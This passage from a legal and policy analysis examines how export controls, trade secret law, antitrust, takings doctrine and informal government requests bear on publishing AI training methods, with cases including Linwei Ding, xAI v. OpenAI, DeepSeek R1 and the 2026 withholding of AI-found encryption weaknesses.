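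The United States dropped its 2015 proposal to control exports of intrusion software and renegotiated the control with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose software flaws or respond to cyberattacks, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a narrower rule in 2021. An AI rule would need a similar exemption for safety warnings from the start, and its drafters would have to define a warning so that competitors could not use the exemption to trade methods.

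### Europe, China and the conferences

The EU's dual-use regulation also has a publication exemption. Its controls on technology do not apply to basic scientific research or to information in the public domain, meaning information available without restrictions on further sharing. The regulation has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule, so a company in Paris can usually explain a controlled method to a Chinese employee in its own office. In other respects it is stricter than the American rules. It does not expressly exempt manuscripts on their way to publication, which allowed the Dutch government to demand its licence. It also defines basic research as work that does not mainly pursue a practical aim, and much research on training methods does pursue one.

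China's commerce ministry has already used its export catalogue to control an algorithm. In August 2020, while President Trump was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministry began requiring a licence to export technology that analyses users' data to recommend content to them individually. This gave the Chinese government a say over whether a buyer could get the algorithm that chooses what TikTok's users see.

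China's rules define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or technical cooperation, such as selling a patent or licensing a trade secret. A freely published paper does not fit this definition well, and the draft additions of October 2026 would not change the definition. In all three systems, governments mainly control private transfers and leave most publication unrestricted.

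American restrictions on people and institutions have come closer to limiting AI publishing, and in two cases conference organisers restricted more than they had to because they misjudged the law. After BIS blacklisted the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE, which runs several large AI conferences, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The regulations did not cover the manuscripts anyway, because authors had submitted them for publication. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced that it could not review or publish work from institutions under American sanctions, and linked to a search tool that also covered many Chinese companies on other lists. After Chinese academic bodies objected, the organisers said that the tool went further than the law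 required and limited the rule to the Treasury's main sanctions list.

The Treasury would be poorly placed to impose broader limits on papers, because Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions statute to restrict "informational materials", which include publications. Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules have no such bar.

### What BIS would have to amend

The Commerce Department could bring AI publications under its rules without a new statute, subject to the First Amendment. It would have to amend several exemptions, because any one of them is enough to exempt a publication. When BIS restricted gun files, it amended the exemption for published material but not the one for fundamental research, which matters little for guns. Leaving the research exemption unchanged for AI would create a large gap, because much AI research comes from universities.

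| Provision | Effect now | Amendment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Control List | No entry for AI training methods in general | Add an entry that defines the covered methods |
| § 734.3(b)(2) | Exempts printed books and periodicals | Exclude text that discloses a listed method |
| § 734.3(b)(3)(iii) | Exempts teaching in university courses | Exclude listed methods |
| § 734.7 | Exempts published information and submitted manuscripts | Add a paragraph (d) that keeps listed methods under control in any form |
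| § 734.8 | Exempts fundamental research that authors intend to publish | Exclude listed methods |
| § 734.10 | Exempts published patents and applications | Exclude listed methods, or rely on secrecy orders |
| § 734.17 | Treats posting controlled encryption software online as an export | Extend to listed methods |

The list entry would be the hardest part to write. It would have to describe dangerous methods in enough detail for researchers to recognise them, but not so much that readers could learn from it what to look for. BIS could begin with its temporary category for items it has not yet classified, which Mayer Brown suggests using for AI models. To make the rules cover federally funded research, the president would probably also have to revise the 1985 directive, which favours classification over lesser restrictions.

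BIS could make a much smaller change by adding a paragraph to section 734.7 on ready-to-run training code posted online and leaving the other exemptions alone. Researchers could still publish every paper, and even the code might be exempt if it came from fundamental research. The full set of amendments would close those gaps, but it would create a licensing system for scientific ideas, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The Justice Department concluded in 1978 that the arms export rules were unconstitutional when they imposed such a system on private cryptographers.

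Any version would also need to address methods that foreigners publish. The regulations apply to all items in the United States, whatever their origin, so an American website hosting a Chinese paper on a listed method could need a licence to let readers in China download it. BIS could avoid this by exempting methods already public abroad, as it did in 2025 for closed models weaker than the best open ones, but a single paper from a foreign laboratory would then end the control on that method for everyone.

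## Company secrecy: trade secrets and unpublished AI methods

Export rules cover a company's training method only while the company keeps it unpublished, and the leading AI companies now withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. Trade secret law helps them by punishing people who steal those methods. But each company decides what to withhold and can change that decision at any time.

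### How publication narrowed

In 2020, OpenAI published the design and size of its language model GPT-3 and the mix of text it was trained on. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed little more than that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next fragment of text and then adjusted using human ratings. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, compute and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Because both reasons favoured secrecy, the case does not show whether OpenAI would withhold a dangerous method that was profitable to publish.

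Google DeepMind had a long tradition of open research, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had placed a six-month embargo on some papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing (Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says the embargo covers papers Google considers strategic, and quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. These accounts all rest on the Financial Times investigation, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

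*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Anthropic lost 5 and Google 6. Part of the fall comes from changes in method, because the researchers revised the indicators, added companies and gathered the information themselves for six companies that had not submitted reports. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but did not disclose its compute in 2025.

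The index covers much more than algorithmic insights, including data, energy use and effects on users, so it is only indirect evidence about methods. It does show that a company can release a model's weights without being open in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30.

Companies are more willing to describe how they test a model than how they make one. Wan and colleagues found that most publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, though seldom in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, reinforces this pattern. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law does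 not require any developer to explain its training method.

### What trade secret law protects

Suppose a company discovers a training method with a compute multiplier of 3, meaning that rivals without it need three times as much compute to get the same result. Two American statutes protect this advantage. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court.

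An unpublished AI method qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it, and if the company that holds it takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The company might restrict access to the code, record who downloads it and have employees sign confidentiality agreements. It does not have to register the method or show it to any official.

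Trade secret law forbids people to acquire a method by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy. It also forbids them to use or disclose a method they know was obtained that way. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out a method from a product) are not improper, so the owner cannot use the Act to stop anyone who learned the method in either way.

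| What happens to the 3x method | What the law does |
|---|---|
| The owner publishes it | Permits publication, and protection ends |
| A rival discovers it independently | Lets the rival use or publish it |
| A rival works it out from the owner's product | Usually permits this, though breaking the terms of use may change the answer |
| An employee copies the code and takes it to a rival | Exposes the employee to a lawsuit and prison, and the rival to a lawsuit if it knowingly acquires or uses the code |
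| An employee joins a rival and applies general skill | Permits it |
| A thief posts it online | Punishes the thief, but may not stop others from using it |

Courts in California have dealt with the last situation. A film industry group sued Andrew Bunner for posting DeCSS, the DVD program at issue in *Corley*, claiming that it contained stolen trade secrets. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar an order against posting the program if the group proved its trade secret claim. The court did not apply Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. The next year a lower appeals court lifted the order because so many people had copied the program that it was probably no longer secret. So a judge can stop a thief from publishing a training method much more easily than the government can stop its inventor,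 but only by acting before the method spreads.

The law on reverse engineering is less clear for AI. A rival can distil a model by sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Companies usually forbid this in their terms of use. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, treats as unsettled whether breaking those terms turns lawful reverse engineering into theft. The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. However, distillation mainly copies what a model can do, so a rival that distilled the company's model would not necessarily learn the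 3x method.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of them at trial, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They mostly concerned training infrastructure, but better software for coordinating chips, like a compute multiplier, gets more training out of the same hardware.

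While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he circulated a document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern scan his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

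In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that involves benefiting a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

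The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

The case shows that the government will prosecute the theft of AI secrets. But Ding had been copying files for almost a year before he stopped, and his punishment was light compared with the 20 years possible for a wilful violation of the export rules. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors also had to show that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, which is hard when a defendant's plans are mainly commercial.

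### Hiring from rivals

Most knowledge probably moves between companies lawfully, when people change jobs. California, home to many leading AI companies, makes this especially easy. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from working in a lawful occupation, so an AI company generally cannot enforce a clause that bars researchers from joining a competitor. Courts in England, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, enforce such clauses if they are reasonable.

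In many American states, a former employer can argue that someone in a very similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. California courts reject this argument. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, traces the rule to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), in which an appeals court reasoned that accepting the argument would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on competing. An engineer who helped develop the 3x method can therefore resign and immediately join a competitor. She may not take the code or use the method, but she will have a better sense of which experiments are worth running, and a court cannot easily separate that judgment from her general skill.

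Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025 and that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described its former employees' conduct but had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, used them or made a job conditional on them.

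xAI's earlier success in a separate suit against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. A judge had barred Li from working at OpenAI until he deleted xAI's material, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. This protected the files, but because Li never started work, xAI could not argue that OpenAI had benefited from what he knew.

Lin dismissed xAI's amended complaint against OpenAI on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend it again. According to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), she wrote that asking candidates about their past work is "a routine part of the hiring process" and does not by itself suggest that a company wants their former employer's secrets. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July.

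Even if xAI had reached trial, it would have had to show that OpenAI used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that owners usually prove use from something visible in the rival's product. In a 2015 software case, the rival's program contained the same peculiar bugs as the original. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), an employee left a self-driving car company to join its former chief executive's new firm, which demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks later. The company won an injunction after an expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently so quickly.

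A stolen method that makes training three times as efficient might leave no trace that its owner could see. A rival would need less compute for training, but companies seldom disclose how much they use, so the owner would not see the saving. If the rival used the saving to train a better model, the improvement would not stand out, because AI companies release better models frequently. Trade secret law therefore protects a training method much better against people who copy files and leave records of doing so than against people who remember the idea and take it with them.

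### DeepSeek R1 and independent discovery

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, but did not explain how. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. It also released the model's weights and a paper describing the method. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025.

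DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, a program scored them, and training made the better ones more likely. The adjustment depends on how each solution compares with the others for the same problem: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where rᵢ is the score of solution i, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. If one solution out of four is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct solution gets +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. This method doesn't require human-written solutions or a second model trained to judge the answers. With repeated training, the model learned to write longer chains of reasoning and check its own work.

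DeepSeek published this scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, as a way to improve a small model's mathematics. The paper looked like a modest efficiency gain, so a censor would have had little reason to stop it. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar approach to training a reasoning model within days of R1's release, so it is unlikely that the idea depended on one stolen document.

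The discovery was not entirely independent, however. OpenAI had announced that the approach worked, which helped other laboratories avoid blind alleys, the kind of help Judge Warren worried about in the *Progressive* case. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek replied in the *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the base model's training data, but accepted that web pages it had collected contained some. Such text could have made R1 more capable, but it would not have revealed how OpenAI had trained o1.

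R1 suggests that a valuable method can stay secret for only a few months once its owner has announced the result. One case is weak evidence, and it probably understates how long secrets last, because OpenAI must have known the method for some time before the preview and outsiders notice only the secrets that get out. Companies may keep other methods secret for years, as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis, though IBM had far fewer competitors working on the same problem.

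Even if nobody rediscovers a secret method, other improvements gradually let rivals catch up. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a rival without a method that cuts compute threefold (a 3x method) needs about a year to match what its owner can do today with the same compute. At a sixfold rate it needs about seven months, at tenfold about six and at twentyfold about four. These are the central estimates of Ho, Scher and their colleagues, and they all assume that the rival keeps up with the general rate of progress. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo would cover most of the period in which a 3x method gives its owner an advantage. For a method as valuable as the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 77x, catching up would take about a year and a half even at the twentyfold rate.

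### How well commercial secrecy protects the public

People who oppose new restrictions can argue that competition already achieves most of what a secrecy law would. The companies with the most chips and the best researchers are the most likely to make dangerous discoveries, and they have strong reasons to keep them secret. The two advances that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable were the transformer, which Google published, and a better balance between model size and training text, which DeepMind published in 2022. If Google now treats such results as the Financial Times reported, it would probably withhold both today, at least for a while, without a government order or a First Amendment dispute.

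Companies also enforce their secrets in court. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) quotes lawyers who attribute the popularity of these suits to competition for engineers and the thin protection that other intellectual property law gives AI. Much of the remaining openness comes from companies such as DeepSeek, which an American secrecy law could not bind.

The argument that commercial secrecy limits the spread of dangerous methods is strong for large, general compute multipliers, because their commercial value roughly matches their potential danger. A method that makes all training three times cheaper is very valuable to its owner and would help anyone trying to build a dangerous model. For other methods, commercial value can be a poor guide to danger. An inexpensive way to strip the safeguards from an open model would be dangerous but hard to sell, so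 its discoverer would have little commercial reason to hide it. A better way to make models refuse harmful requests might give a company an advantage with cautious customers, and the company could keep it secret even though the public would be safer if every developer used it.

Commercial secrecy also lasts only as long as it is profitable. A company that trails the leader may gain more from publishing, which attracts users and recruits and makes the leader's secret less valuable. DeepSeek became world-famous by publishing R1. Google's embargo is temporary, and a company that runs short of money may sell its methods to any buyer. The American companies that keep their methods secret have not promised the public that they will continue.

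How carefully companies guard their secrets also depends on how much losing them would harm the company, which may be much less than it would harm the public. A firm that loses a 3x method to a foreign intelligence service can still use the method and may barely notice the loss. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility because it affects more than the companies. Barnett and Scher list the protection of algorithmic secrets, and how government could promote it, as topics for further research.

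Secrecy can also keep regulators from learning about risks. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former DeepMind researchers said the laboratory had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If they are right, the same approval process that protects valuable methods also suppresses findings that outsiders need to judge a model. This problem may grow as AI systems do more of the research inside companies, because outsiders cannot see how fast the companies' methods are improving. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose giving the government and the public more visibility into that work.

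A secrecy law would add most where companies have the least interest of their own in secrecy, for example by requiring better security or by covering dangerous methods with no commercial value. But requiring companies to publish less would worsen the problem of hidden risks unless the law also required them to tell the government more.

### Where companies would resist

The leading companies might welcome a ban on publishing powerful training methods, since it would hurt universities, start-ups and open developers more. Fist and colleagues list concentrating power in a few companies among the ways that new regulation could go wrong. Companies have already accused one another of misusing secrecy. After Apple sued OpenAI over hardware secrets in July 2026, OpenAI filed counterclaims in November, alleging that Apple had stolen its secrets and designed its employment practices to "trap" staff,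 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

The same companies would probably resist a rule requiring them to submit their methods for review. Reviewers might leak a method, or leave government for a competitor. If a reviewer decided that a 3x method was too dangerous to use, the company would lose the commercial advantage that secrecy was meant to protect.

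#### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. It objected when Congress let the agency disclose some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. Its claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that such secrets would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could amount to a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because it knew the agency might disclose them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell.

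*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) lets the government require a company to reveal a secret in exchange for a licence, if the rules are clear beforehand. But AI developers do not need a federal licence to sell models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which involved raisin growers, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a special benefit that the government can trade for property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court relied on *Monsanto* to strike down a Massachusetts law that could have made the secret ingredients of cigarettes public. A law that required an AI company to publish a secret method would face the same objection.

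A ban on publishing the method would take much less from the company, which could still use it. An academic who had hoped to use the result to get a job or start a company might lose more, but would have as much trouble proving the loss as inventors under secrecy orders do. If the government barred a company from using its own method, the company's claim for compensation would be stronger, though courts often let governments prohibit harmful uses of property without paying.

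#### Antitrust

Each company may decide on its own to keep a method secret, but companies that agree to do so together risk breaking the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. The physicists who stopped publishing in 1940 did not have this problem because, unlike the AI companies, they were not selling competing products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers for agreeing to hold back competition in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop.

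AI companies that agreed not to publish certain methods could answer an antitrust challenge by arguing that the agreement protected the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A narrow agreement to delay one clearly hazardous paper would be easier to justify than a general pact to stop publishing methods, especially if the companies consulted the Justice Department first. The Defense Production Act also gives a defence to companies that join voluntary agreements under government supervision. Otherwise, companies that wanted joint secrecy would be safest asking Congress to require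 it.

#### Trade secret exceptions

Laws that require openness about AI usually let companies withhold trade secrets. SB 53 allows a developer to remove trade secrets from the safety documents it publishes, along with information that would threaten its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. However, the developer decides first what counts as a secret, and readers cannot check that decision because they cannot see the removed text.

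The law also lets officials learn about a risk in confidence, without publishing the method behind it. Large developers send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and California exempts these summaries from its public records law. Certain employees who work on safety can report a serious danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities without retaliation. Federal trade secret law protects people who reveal a secret to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. That protection would not cover an engineer who believed the 3x method was dangerous but did not suspect that anyone had broken the law.

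## Codebreaking results that AI companies withheld in 2026

In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who were testing their companies' unreleased AI models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the United States government, consulted it on what to make public and kept their methods secret.

These weaknesses are mathematical results found by AI. They are not algorithmic insights, because nobody could use them to train a more capable or cheaper model, but they raise the same problem. Private companies discovered a procedure with their own staff and money, others could copy it after reading it, and nobody could recall it once it was public. No born-secret rule covers codes, so the companies and officials had to work out together what to say.

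### From private talks to a public warning

Most accounts of the early stages rest on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

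The New York Times described the request in more detail on 3 December. Its sources said that in recent weeks the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request, Faisal writes. He also relays a report that in mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, barred staff from using the company's models on mathematics that might defeat encryption. If both reports are right, OpenAI restricted the work at about the time the NSA asked it to, though outsiders cannot tell which came first.

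*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes speculation in late November that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem whose solution could have big implications for encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a theoretical attack that its unreleased Claude models had helped find. The attack concerned newer encryption standards, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had adopted to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic said the work had no immediate practical use, and independent cryptographers agreed.

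On Wednesday 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to the newer standards. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies as well as the threat from quantum computers. In a separate statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office, it confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three agencies assessed the matter with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not say which systems were affected, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes.

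Late that day Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly endorsed the government's advice. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that private briefings preceded the endorsement. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had received one. "No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote in a post quoted in *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026).

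Reporters could not tell at first whether the warning concerned Anthropic's published papers, NDTV Profit noted. The Financial Times then reported that unpublished findings had prompted it. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the newspaper quoted Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calling the discovery "new" and "valid". He too saw no immediate danger.

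On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on OpenAI's website. The companies said they had found the weaknesses separately in recent months, promptly reported them, and then worked with the government, "including close consultation on what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's newer standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

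The companies' statement did not make clear whether they had paused, and it did not mention the reported request. They defended testing their models' codebreaking abilities before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Journalists at the news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), thought the companies appeared to be confirming that their tests continued. That is a reasonable reading, but the wording also fits the reported arrangement in which only a small team carries on.

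### What the companies published and what they kept back

The companies still published other mathematical work. On 6 October, while the private talks were apparently under way, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

| Result | What the companies made public | What they kept back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics, October | 722 manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check | The model |
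| Anthropic's work on newer encryption standards, November | Four papers | The models that helped |
| Weaknesses in encryption now in use, December | Their existence, their separate discovery by two companies, and the safety of the newer standards | The systems affected, the methods and the dates of discovery |

The companies published work whose practical use to an attacker seemed remote and withheld work that affected systems people rely on today. A rule based on subject matter would not have made this distinction, because Anthropic's November papers and the secret findings both concern ways to attack encryption. An equivalent of Restricted Data for codebreaking would have covered both. Screening the 722 manuscripts by subject would also have been hard, because much encryption depends on number theory, and a theorem with no obvious use may later help a codebreaker.

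The December disclosure resembles the American biosecurity board's 2011 recommendation to publish the conclusions of the bird flu papers without the methods. That plan failed partly because nobody set up a way to give the details to people who needed them. In 2026 the government and the companies at least briefed some large firms privately. Most other organisations did not need the details, because they could protect themselves by adopting standards that NIST had already published. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

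The upgrade may also let the secrecy end, because publishing the weaknesses will do much less harm once most organisations have replaced the vulnerable encryption. Spies could still use the weaknesses to read messages they had already collected. A government that withheld a dangerous AI training method would have no obvious date for releasing it, because nobody can install an upgrade that makes other people's chips less useful.

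Rival laboratories have learned even from partial disclosure that AI models can find weaknesses in current encryption and that two companies have done so independently. OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model similarly helped competitors in 2024 by showing that the approach worked. Withholding the dates of discovery makes it harder for rivals to estimate how far behind they are.

### Whether anyone gave an order

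Neither the agencies nor the companies publicly mentioned an order, a licence requirement or a decision to classify the findings, so the companies appear to have withheld them voluntarily. This is not conclusive, because the government can act privately. Commerce's June letter restricting Anthropic's models, for example, was private until Anthropic disclosed it.

The US government would have had difficulty using its existing powers to block publication. Ordinary classification does not cover discoveries that a company funds itself, though the NSA could classify its own analysis of them. A secrecy order requires a patent application. The Commerce Department could perhaps have required a licence for sharing an unpublished method with foreign employees, but its exemption for published information would have made it harder to stop a paper.

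The government could also have asked a court to stop publication. A working attack on widely used encryption would come closer to meeting Justice Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage than any paper on training AI. But the agencies had publicly denied that there was an immediate and widespread threat, and a defendant would have quoted those denials. The government could have answered that publishing the method would itself create the threat.

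#### The June order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns the most capable AI models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Section 3 requires the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They must then design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says a review can last up to 30 days.

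Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Lawyers writing for Just Security argue that the administration could not have made review compulsory without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

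Reddy writes that within weeks of the order, the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. HSF Kramer cites reports that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of users. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA's scrutiny resembles "a secret regulatory regime". He names neither the models nor his sources, so this claim needs confirmation.

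The framework fits the codebreaking results poorly because it concerns the release of models, and a company can publish a theorem while keeping the model that found it, as OpenAI did in October. Even compulsory review of models would not by itself have stopped a paper describing the weaknesses. The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate on software flaws. This is more relevant, but the companies found the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, not in software. The order may have helped indirectly by giving companies a reason to show the NSA their unreleased models.

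The agencies linked their December warning to a different order, Executive Order 14412, which was also signed in June and is meant to speed up the government's move to the newer encryption. According to the Free Press Journal, the order's deadlines for the most important systems are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures. The order explains why the agencies could tell organisations to upgrade, but it does not cover who may publish a codebreaking result.

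The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said in a statement on 5 December that AI companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". That accord, which six technology companies signed with Trump in September, is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

#### When a request becomes coercion

Companies may agree to a request because they fear the consequences of refusing. In June the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, suggested that the ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Anthropic and its competitors knew from that episode that the government could interrupt a company's business in an afternoon.

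The First Amendment limits this kind of pressure. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the Supreme Court treated its notices as an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court reaffirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into doing so.

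Nothing public suggests that the NSA threatened OpenAI or Anthropic. A request backed by an explanation of the danger is persuasion, and both companies say they reported the weaknesses themselves. If there had been a threat, the companies would be best placed to complain, but they depend on the government's goodwill. An employee who wanted to publish would struggle to sue, because a confidentiality agreement would normally prevent publication anyway.

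### Why officials and companies might prefer an informal arrangement

Because the arrangement was informal, the companies and officials could act quickly, without waiting for a statute, a definition of dangerous mathematics or a court hearing. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. A formal system would have had to exist before the discovery, and its drafters would probably have had hacking tools or weapons in mind instead of proofs.

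It also encourages companies to come forward. OpenAI and Anthropic reported findings that no known rule required them to report. If reporting a discovery could trigger a licence requirement or let the government take control of the work, some companies might look less hard for dangerous results or describe them less frankly. According to VandeHei, the talks stayed secret for months, which suggests that the small group involved trusted one another.

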